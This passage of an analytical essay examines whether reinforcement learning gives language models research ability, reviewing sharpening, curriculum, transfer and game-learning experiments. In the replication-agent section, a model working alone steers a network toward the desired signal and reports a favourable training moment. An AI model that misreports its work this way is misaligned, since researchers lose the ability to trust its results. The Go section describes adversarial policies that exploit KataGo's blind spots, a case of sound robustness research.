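The more serious problem is selection. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), objected that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that the negative relationship among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection". Dice can illustrate how this happens. Suppose each scientist gets two independent rolls, one for early achievement and one for later achievement, and counts as elite if they total 10 or more. An elite scientist who rolled 4 for early achievement must have rolled 6 for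 later achievement, while those who rolled 6 for early achievement average only 5 for later achievement. This makes a slow start seem to help among the elite, even though the early roll has no effect on the later one.

Güllich and colleagues had considered a narrow range of scores, and the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme on a second measurement, as other statistical explanations. They replied that neither fits a negative relationship. Selection of the kind Nivard describes does fit a negative relationship, and *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports that it can produce such reversals by itself. That paper used simulations and records from chess and athletics, so it remains unclear how much of the pattern among Nobel laureates comes from selection. Restricting a study to experts can also hide real influences. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* discusses the objection that such studies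 leave out most of the variation in cognitive ability, so they may miss a real link between ability and success.

Even without these problems, the comparisons could not show that breadth causes discovery, because nobody assigned young scientists at random to specialise or explore. Unusually curious people may both study several subjects and ask better questions, and a secure income may give people time for outside interests and risky research.

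### How far the findings apply to models

All the scientists in these studies could already do research. Comparing laureates with nominees may help explain what separates outstanding researchers from very good ones, but it can't show whether practice turns someone who only executes known methods into a researcher, which is what we want to know about AI models.

The burden of knowledge applies much less to models, because they are trained on text from nearly every field. A model does not need years of further study to connect chemistry with biology, or a larger team to supply the missing expertise. If lack of time to read were the main barrier to original work, models should already be far ahead of people. They may still lack practical laboratory knowledge that nobody writes down, and results published after their training.

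The findings on early specialisation are also a weaker guide to AI, because breadth may help people for reasons that do not apply to models. Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first two are that people who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them, and less likely to burn out or get stuck in work they dislike. Neither applies to a model, which does not choose a career or tire of one. The third is that varied practice makes people more flexible thinkers and better learners, much as variation is supposed to encourage adaptive expertise. If so, training across many fields should help models too. But if curiosity explains both the breadth and the discoveries, broad training will not necessarily give a model what made the laureates original.

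The arithmetic behind the equal-odds rule still applies, and models can make far more attempts than any person. A model with a hit rate of only 0.02%, a hundredth of the rate in the earlier example, would still average one hit in 5,000 attempts. But someone has to find that hit among thousands of failures. A proof checker can do much of this work in mathematics, but in most sciences finding the hit takes experiments and years of use by other researchers. The calculation of the chance of at least one hit also assumes independent attempts. Attempts by the same model come from the same weights, so they may all miss the same ideas, whereas 5,000 papers by different scientists reflect different training and hunches.

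Models also receive different feedback from the kind scientists get. Scientists choose many of their own problems and learn slowly, through failed experiments, rejections and other people's reactions, whether they chose well, whereas a model in training usually gets a quick score on a problem someone else set. Quick scoring makes practice far more efficient for execution, but it does not refute the evidence from humans that success under familiar conditions reveals little about originality. The result of Uzzi et al. raises a related difficulty, because any route to a correct answer earns full reward, so an unusual combination earns a higher score only where the usual methods fail.

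## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Researchers can test the effect of practice more cleanly on a language model than on a scientist, because they can copy the model, train only one copy and give both the same problems. Since 2025 several groups have used this design to test whether reinforcement learning lets a model reach solutions it couldn't reach before. If training only makes a model produce solutions it could already reach more often, researchers call the effect sharpening. Sharpening fits the execution hypothesis, since a sharpened model is more reliable but has no new methods.

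### What repeated attempts reveal

A language model picks each token partly at random, so its attempts at the same problem differ. The measure pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. With *k* = 1, the average is the ordinary score. With *k* in the hundreds, it comes closer to showing which problems the model can solve at all, because even a method the model uses once in a hundred attempts will usually turn up.

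Training can raise the ordinary score and lower the score at large *k*. Suppose a base model has *p* = 0.02 on every problem in a test. It scores 2% at *k* = 1 and 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%, at *k* = 256. Suppose training then makes the model solve 60% of the problems on every attempt but leaves it unable to solve the other 40%. The trained model scores 60% at every *k*. That is 30 times the base model's score at *k* = 1, but the base model scores higher from *k* = 46 onward.

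### Evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found curves that crossed in this way in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by RL with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

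Lucky guesses could inflate these figures, since a mathematics problem counts as solved whenever the final answer is right. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level word problems and 5 of 6 competition problems. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass every test.

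The researchers also calculated how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions to two competition problems. These solutions were among those the base model was already likely to write. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, scored higher than its base model at every point on the curve.

If RL mostly sharpens, better sampling from the base model should give much the same benefit without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A model assigns each complete answer a probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Karan and Du raised these probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. For example, if one answer is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as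 probable.

Calculating this exactly would mean going through every possible answer. Their program instead starts with one answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and uses the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. It repeats this many times. The method nearly matched a model trained by RL on mathematics when tested on mathematics problems, and did better than that model on programming tasks. The method needs more computing for each answer, but no training problems or answer checker. Much of what RL added on these tests was therefore probably already available in the base model.

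*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar check on a model with 1.5 billion weights. It identifies 29 school-level problems that the model got wrong before RL if it always chose its most probable token, but got right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the model without RL solved all 29. Much of the early improvement from RL came from learning to present answers in the required format. But a further 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

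Even pure sharpening can be very useful, because a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is little help to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

### Why a model cannot learn from a problem it never solves

We should expect sharpening from this kind of training, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* = 0.02 of succeeding, a group of 16 attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, chance of including a success, so the model can often learn from the problem. With *p* = one in a million, even a group of 128 attempts includes a success only about 0.013% of the time. A training run that makes 16 attempts at each of 48 such problems per step would have only slightly better than even odds of producing a single success in 1,000 steps.

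Training also makes a model's attempts more alike, which may be why some rare solutions disappear. But when Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large *k*, so lost variety is only part of the explanation.

A model can sometimes reach a very unlikely solution by getting better at the individual steps. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, so it completes all six one time in a million (0.1⁶). If easier practice raises its success on each step to one in two, it completes all six one time in 64 (0.5⁶), and 128 attempts will include a complete solution about 87% of the time. RL can then reinforce that solution. So evidence that RL sharpens existing skills on short problems doesn't rule out new abilities on longer ones.

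### Building a path to unsolved problems

ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained a model with RL for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training expanded what the model could solve on letter puzzles where the base model did poorly. The paper adds that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

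For a cleaner test, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours.

A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary pass/fail training did not improve it. Sun, Cao and colleagues then gave partial credit, scoring each program by the share of test cases it passed. This let the model learn even from a group of programs that all failed, because some passed more tests than others. Training on partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, so they used it as a warm-up and then switched back to pass/fail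 rewards. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the model found the key strategy, and its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence that RL can sometimes take a model beyond what it could already do in a practical number of attempts. But the starting model's chance of success may not have been zero, because failing all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles is still compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 4,000. The starting model had also gone through some training after text prediction, so it was not strictly a base model.

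The people who designed the puzzles already knew the strategy, though it was new to the model. They also supplied 742 similar puzzles for practice and the test cases that made partial credit possible, and a scientist working on an open problem often has neither.

Worked examples can also get a model started on problems it rarely or never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, gave five models of 7 or 8 billion weights 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limits of their ability. They chose ten problems that a model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to these, the smaller model learned from them, and ordinary RL followed. After three rounds, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests was 9.8 percentage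 points above the base models' score, whereas RL without the teacher had lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the new ability came from the teacher, as in distillation, but no teacher knows the solution to an open research problem.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Before the factory puzzles, several of the same researchers studied which kinds of new problem RL prepares a model for. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrowed three categories from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. For each category, the team trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 mathematics problems and tested it on problems that differed from the training set in a controlled way.

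| Kind of generalisation | Practice | Test | Effect of training on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on harder cases | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a dodecagon | Often large gains, which fade as difficulty rises |
| Compositional: two skills together | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Usually little or no gain |
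| Transformative: a different approach | Count the five-letter words that three Cs, two As and two Ts can form | Count the *n*-letter words that three letters can form, using each at most *n* − 1 times | Accuracy usually stays near zero |

In the word-counting example, the practised method is to list the cases for each number of Cs and add them up, which becomes laborious when *n* is large. It is better to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use the same letter throughout. For five-letter words, that gives 243 − 3 = 240.

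The exploratory results varied by subject. On logic puzzles, practice at the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after practice at levels 1 to 4.

Training raised accuracy on one of the separate skills by nearly 70 percentage points, but accuracy on problems that needed two skills together typically rose by only a few points. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. One group of transformative problems gained 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of them. In another group, which involved the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on ordinary problems by 56 points but cut it on unconventional ones from 70% to 40%. This resembles Luchins's water jar experiment, in which a practised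 method kept people from finding a simpler solution.

The transformative problems come closest to measuring research ability, although the model does not choose them. The results show that practising one strategy does not by itself teach a model a different one. They are weaker evidence about what RL could do if the familiar strategy regularly failed on the training problems, because the model did not train on such problems.

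The same doubt applies to the results on combined skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that OMEGA's training never rewarded the model for combining skills, so they designed an experiment that did. It used 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. One function removes repeated neighbours, so *aab* becomes *ab*. Another puts quotation marks around every letter. Applying them in that order to *aab* gives «a»«b». Reversing the order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks now separate the repeated letters.

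The researchers first taught all 25 functions to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They then hid the definitions and applied RL, with some functions used for practice and combinations of the others kept for the test. A model that practised only single functions reached about 90% on single functions but almost never solved chains of three or more. Practising pairs with RL taught models something general about chaining functions. Their scores rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although they had never practised chains that long. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs did not teach this, and raised its score on chains of three by less than one percentage point.

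Yuan and colleagues also used the experiment to criticise the usual reading of pass@*k*. As *k* grew, the untrained model caught up with the trained one on easy chains, but the trained model kept a large lead on hard chains, which the untrained model almost never solved. Reporting one average for easy and hard problems can hide the new skill, a mistake they call the "reranking illusion".

This criticism does not fully explain the earlier results. Yue and colleagues also compared the two models on individual competition problems, and the base model could solve nearly all of the problems that the trained model solved. Their tests may have contained few problems that required a new skill the model could learn.

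The string experiment shows a new ability to combine known methods, but it doesn't show a model discovering a useful combination. Each problem stated which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only had to work out the result.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved that, for a simplified language model, pass/fail training can be hopelessly slow on problems that the base model cannot already solve. They made four main assumptions:

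- Each question has exactly one correct answer, which is *N* tokens long, with *v* possible tokens at each position.
- The model is linear, meaning that training changes only the weight it gives to each of a fixed set of features.
- Some choice of weights always scores the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin γ, provided the earlier tokens are correct.
- The reward is accurate, and is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

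If the base model answers a question correctly with probability α, the number of graded attempts needed to reduce the error rate on such questions to ε grows roughly as (1/α + 1/ε)/γ². This is manageable when α is 0.02, since 1/α is 50. But if the model does no better than choosing tokens at random, α is 1/*v*ᴺ, where *v* is the number of possible tokens and N is the length of the answer in tokens. With ten possible tokens and a six-token answer, 1/α is a million, and each further token multiplies it by ten.

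The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no other algorithm that learns from the same pass/fail rewards can do much better. Also in the worst case, training a base model by text prediction until it does better than random choice on the hardest questions takes about as many worked examples as training it to answer them.

Feedback on every token removes the barrier. The number of graded attempts then depends on *N* × *v*, which is 60 in the example instead of a million. It is like opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit, rather than one that responds only when all six are right. In a simulation with 128-token answers, the base model had almost no chance of answering 4 of the 32 types of question correctly. Rewarding only the final answer left all four near zero, while rewarding each token raised the average.

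The theorem doesn't prove that RL on a real model cannot find new solutions. Real training changes a network's features as well as their weights, and most research problems have many acceptable solutions. The theorem also describes the worst case, in which practice on easier questions does not help with harder ones. In the factory puzzles, by contrast, partial success led to complete success.

The proof does show how valuable step-by-step feedback is, but such feedback is hard to provide for research because someone would have to judge whether a half-finished idea was promising. That judgment is a large part of research taste.

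### When each side is right

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether RL creates new capabilities depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu looks at whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when told which one to take.

| Case | Complete solutions before RL | Individual steps | Expected effect of RL |
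|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model finds them sometimes | Reliable | They become more frequent, with little change at large *k* |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or absent | Reliable | The model can learn the combination if some attempts succeed; otherwise it first needs examples, easier stages or partial credit |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or absent | Missing or unreliable | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

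Qu tested the idea on three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations. Qu varied what the models had learned before RL, and then gave them all the same RL training. The results for the Qwen3 model were:

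| Learned before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model that had learned both operations separately could perform each one perfectly, but RL didn't improve it because the model never produced a complete solution. After 100 mixed examples, RL greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. After 300, the model could solve most of them before RL, and RL mainly made it more reliable.

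A Gemma model that had never seen the operations mixed did improve with RL, and its single-attempt accuracy rose from 0% to 47.6%. According to Qu's records, before RL the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. A few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for RL to improve the model.

Testing the individual steps was less informative. Some models failed the second operation when Qu tested it alone but used it correctly within longer problems, and RL improved these models. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that testing the steps is better than counting complete solutions.

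Even so, the framework explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, and the sceptics are right about ordinary pass/fail training on problems a base model already solves sometimes. The factory puzzles and string functions look like composition-limited cases, and the optimists are right about them if the model gets some early successes or partial credit. OMEGA's transformative problems are harder to classify. The model may have lacked the necessary idea, or it may have had all the pieces but combined them too rarely to earn a reward.

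### How far small-model results reach

The models trained in these experiments had 1 to 32 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer. AI companies' leading models are much larger and have practised on a far wider range of tasks.

Experiments on small models may underestimate how much RL adds to large ones, for two reasons. First, although a large model learns no more than a small one from a group of attempts that all fail, a better base model starts with a higher *p*. If a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts and a large model solves it once in 1,000, then 128 attempts by the large model include a success about 12% of the time. Second, a large collection of tasks may happen to contain easier versions of its hardest problems, which would provide the stages that Sun, Cao and colleagues had to design.

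These experiments could also be too encouraging, because the clearest gains came on artificial tasks with exact checkers and steps that the researchers knew in advance. Real research problems rarely divide into such clear steps, and a model may not be able to tell which of its skills are relevant.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat these comparisons on the leading models, because companies rarely release the base versions. Even if researchers had access, pass@*k* would be practical only for short tasks. Giving a model 256 attempts at a competition problem takes little compute, but 256 attempts at a research project lasting several days would take a great deal, and without an automatic checker, experts would have to judge every result.

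## Whether trained skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks

The model that learned to solve the factory puzzles showed only that practice on such puzzles can produce new solutions to them. Researchers also have to apply their skills to problems unlike those they practiced on. Board-game programs are the simplest place to start, because some became experts through practice alone, without copying human games.

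### Game programs

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals thought gave away too much territory. Some commentators took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games, and it estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would choose this move. But it also looked ahead through possible continuations and estimated which were likely to win. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

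AlphaZero dispensed with human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses these numbers to search ahead, which gives it improved probabilities π. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result *z*, then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

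The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second shrinks as the network's choice of moves gets closer to the search's. The next search uses this improved network, so it finds better moves.

Self-play avoids the problem of attempts that all fail, because one side's loss is the other side's win. The search also provides feedback on every move, which language models rarely get. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. In a 1,000-game match with Stockfish, the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

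Go programs trained through vast practice have weaknesses that amateurs do not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly from self-play and is stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs can beat it. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and used it to beat KataGo without a computer. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including extra practice against the attack, but newly trained opponents overcame all of them.

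Good players rarely build such rings of stones, so KataGo probably had little practice with them. A person who understands why surrounded stones die can apply the same reasoning to a ring. KataGo's expertise was therefore partly routine, even within the rules of Go. However, the attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, and nobody has searched for a grandmaster's weaknesses so thoroughly.

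*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AlphaZero had learned anything about chess that people could use. To find concepts, the researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger in lines of play AlphaZero chose than in lines it rejected. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. All four did better on the new ones. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

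Self-play thus produced methods that were new to human experts and that they could learn, which is part of research ability. But the rules defined the problem and determined who won, so the program never had to choose what was worth pursuing. Its skill was also limited to one game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each of their three games, and the chess network can't play Go. Only the training method, which people had invented, carried over from game to game.

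### From mathematics to other subjects

A language model uses the same weights for every subject, so practice in one can help or harm its work in another. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Across model families and sizes, models trained with RL did much better on tasks outside mathematics, while those trained on worked solutions often got worse at them, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

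The difference is probably because a model in RL learns from text it wrote itself, so training mostly adjusts how often it does things it already does. Imitation training pushes it towards another writer's wording at every token, which can disrupt unrelated abilities.

A later experiment found the same contrast within mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples, which a program could check, and then gave them ordinary mathematics tests. On school-level word problems, the starting model scored 83%, the model trained by imitation 82%, and the model also trained with RL 88%. On a harder test, RL raised the score from 13% to 65%. The five-point gain on the word problems is better evidence of transfer, because the starting model already formatted those answers correctly. Some of the gain on the harder test may have come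 from learning the expected format.

Transfer also depends on the subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics. Science improved somewhat after training on other subjects, while logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model practised them directly. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found that practice at choosing the best of several mathematics solutions made a model better at choosing between programs, but practice with programs did little to improve its choice of mathematics solutions. The paper suggests this is partly because software tests are less reliable, since a faulty program can pass a short list of them.

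*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on ordinary chat requests, using scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. These models improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models that had practised mathematics with verifiable rewards. This suggests that most of the gain from both kinds of training probably comes from making better use of mathematics the model had already absorbed from text, the sharpening that Yue and colleagues described, rather than from new mathematical skill.

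A little algebra shows why transfer can be positive, absent or harmful. Let *g*ₐ be the direction in which a small change to the weights improves subject A fastest, and *g*_b the same for subject B. A training step of size η on subject A changes performance on B by roughly

η (*g*ₐ · *g*_b)

The dot product is positive if the two directions are similar, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they conflict. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares these directions to estimate which subjects help others, so that a developer can schedule more practice on the helpful ones. It too found that transfer varied sharply with the training subject.

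Given these experiments, Sutton's remark that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere" is too strong, at least for RL. On this evidence, language models also have a better record of transfer than people, whose practice at chess or music seems to do little for other subjects. But nearly all the tests were exercises with known answers, so they measured how far execution carries over. They do not show whether practice at mathematics improves the ability to find a new method in biology.

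### An agent trained to replicate papers

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, on tasks closer to research. Faraday has 27 billion weights and directs a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which writes the code. In each task, Faraday receives a published paper with one results figure removed. It has one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to run an experiment and produce its own version of the figure. Papers leave out many details, and the original experiment often won't fit into an hour, so Faraday has to decide what to simplify.

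No program can check such work exactly, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 as a judge. It examined the agent's code as well as its figure and scored the attempt on five points:

- how closely the figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it acted honestly.

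The judge also estimated how much each step contributed, so a sensible decision could earn more credit than a pointless detour in the same attempt.

Faraday practised on 242 figures from machine-learning papers and was tested on 68 figures from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and materials research. On 60% of the test figures, it scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working without Faraday. Its average score was 8% above GPT-5.5's and 6% above Claude's. Before reinforcement learning, the same small model with the same access to GPT-5.5 had been the weakest agent in the comparison, so the improvement came from practice.

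The researchers' examples suggest that Faraday learned to judge how to run a fair experiment, which is one part of research taste. One task was to train a network to produce a timed signal, and the first attempts failed. GPT-5.5, working as Faraday's assistant, tried to build the finished network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. When GPT-5.5 worked alone, it nudged the network towards the desired signal and then picked a favourable moment in training to report.

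Faraday's advantage may be overstated, partly because it was trained to score well with the judge that later marked the test. To give GPT-5.5 a similar chance, Falck and colleagues rewrote its instructions 24 times in light of the judge's comments, but this barely helped. They also compared the judge's rankings with those of human experts, on tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them. On average, the judge and an expert ranked a pair of attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with about 65% for two experts. Experts also looked at 41 cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday. They preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them, when a random choice among the three would give about 14. This supports the judge in those cases but does not show that experts prefer Faraday overall.

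Faraday's RL training did not include the test papers, but the model may already have encountered them. All the papers were well known, and every agent did better on older ones. Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models' text-prediction training included more about the older papers.

Replication also leaves out most of what makes research original, because the paper being replicated supplies the question, the claim and the main method. To test something closer to innovation, the researchers had Claude invent 20 variations on published experiments, each with a different dataset or claim. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. The researchers warn that nobody had checked whether the judge agrees with people on such tasks. Claude, rather than Faraday, had also chosen the questions.

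### Learning a new game from experience

Researchers working on an unfamiliar problem also have to learn as they go. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models can do this using *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. Models received the rules and played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. They were encouraged to take notes and learn from their mistakes, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted.

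GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement. Their main weakness was managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. The figures fit a deck of 24 cards that loses one card per round through normal play, so that a player who takes *f* fatigue per round gets about 24/(1 + *f*) rounds:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
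|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models also explored too little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but every model used a single type for at least half of its practice playthroughs. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more. The models could therefore make some use of lessons they hadn't learned on their own.

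The expert figures come from one player, who reached 20 of the 21 objectives after long experience with the game. Epoch AI guessed that a new human player would reach between 0 and 8 of them on the first try, but it had not yet measured how fast people improve. The models tested are no longer the latest, and scores on another test of learning in new games have since changed greatly.

That test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that an agent enters a simple game on a coloured grid without being told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment, work out how the game responds and what counts as winning, and plan. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number a typical successful human needed. The Decoder notes that the formula squares this ratio, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human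 gets about a quarter of the credit.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often identified what an action did but failed to derive a general rule from it. They sometimes misidentified the game as another one from their training, which resembles the Einstellung effect in chess players.

Part of the problem was memory. The standard testing program discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history instead of dropping old moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang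 and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has a model write each game's rules as code, test the code against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this program, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 99% on the public games without any change to model weights, with Claude Fable 5 retrying the games on which Opus scored below 80.

Newer models need less help. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers results from December 4, the scores are now:

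| Model | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The human figures come from tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* claims that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people beat each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

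GPT-6 Astra's methods look a lot like small-scale science. In a maze game with guards, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it discovered them, and checked its predictions against what it saw. This is good evidence that a model can discover how an unfamiliar system works. But ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals. Each game also has a solution its designer put in, so the test measures discovery within a given problem without testing whether a model can choose the problem itself.

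The results on ARC-AGI-3 and *Earthborne Rangers* may differ because of the feedback as well as the age of the models. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one unexpected result can disprove a theory. In a card game, a good decision can turn out badly through luck, and it takes many playthroughs to find out which deck is best. Much research is like the card game in this respect.

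### Transfer or broader training

A model that does well on a supposedly new task may have applied its skills to something unfamiliar, or its training may have been so broad that the task was not new to it. A task can be familiar even if its exact answers were not in the training data, since a model that has practised on a thousand similar games has an advantage in the next one.

The card game *Slay the Spire 2* illustrates the difficulty of finding an unfamiliar task. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the game, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model's training data can't have covered the game, but it probably included a great deal about the popular original.

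*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that that year's leading models could still reason well only where they had good knowledge, and that this had created new forms of contamination. A developer can gain an advantage without copying a test's hidden puzzles, by using the public examples to generate many more of the same kind. Outsiders cannot tell how much a model has trained on such puzzles.

Comparing a model's first attempts with its later ones can help distinguish broader training from a better ability to learn. Broader training should raise the starting score, while a better ability to learn should make scores rise faster from one attempt to the next. In *Earthborne Rangers*, scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started higher. Epoch AI took this as evidence that models remain limited by what their training covers.

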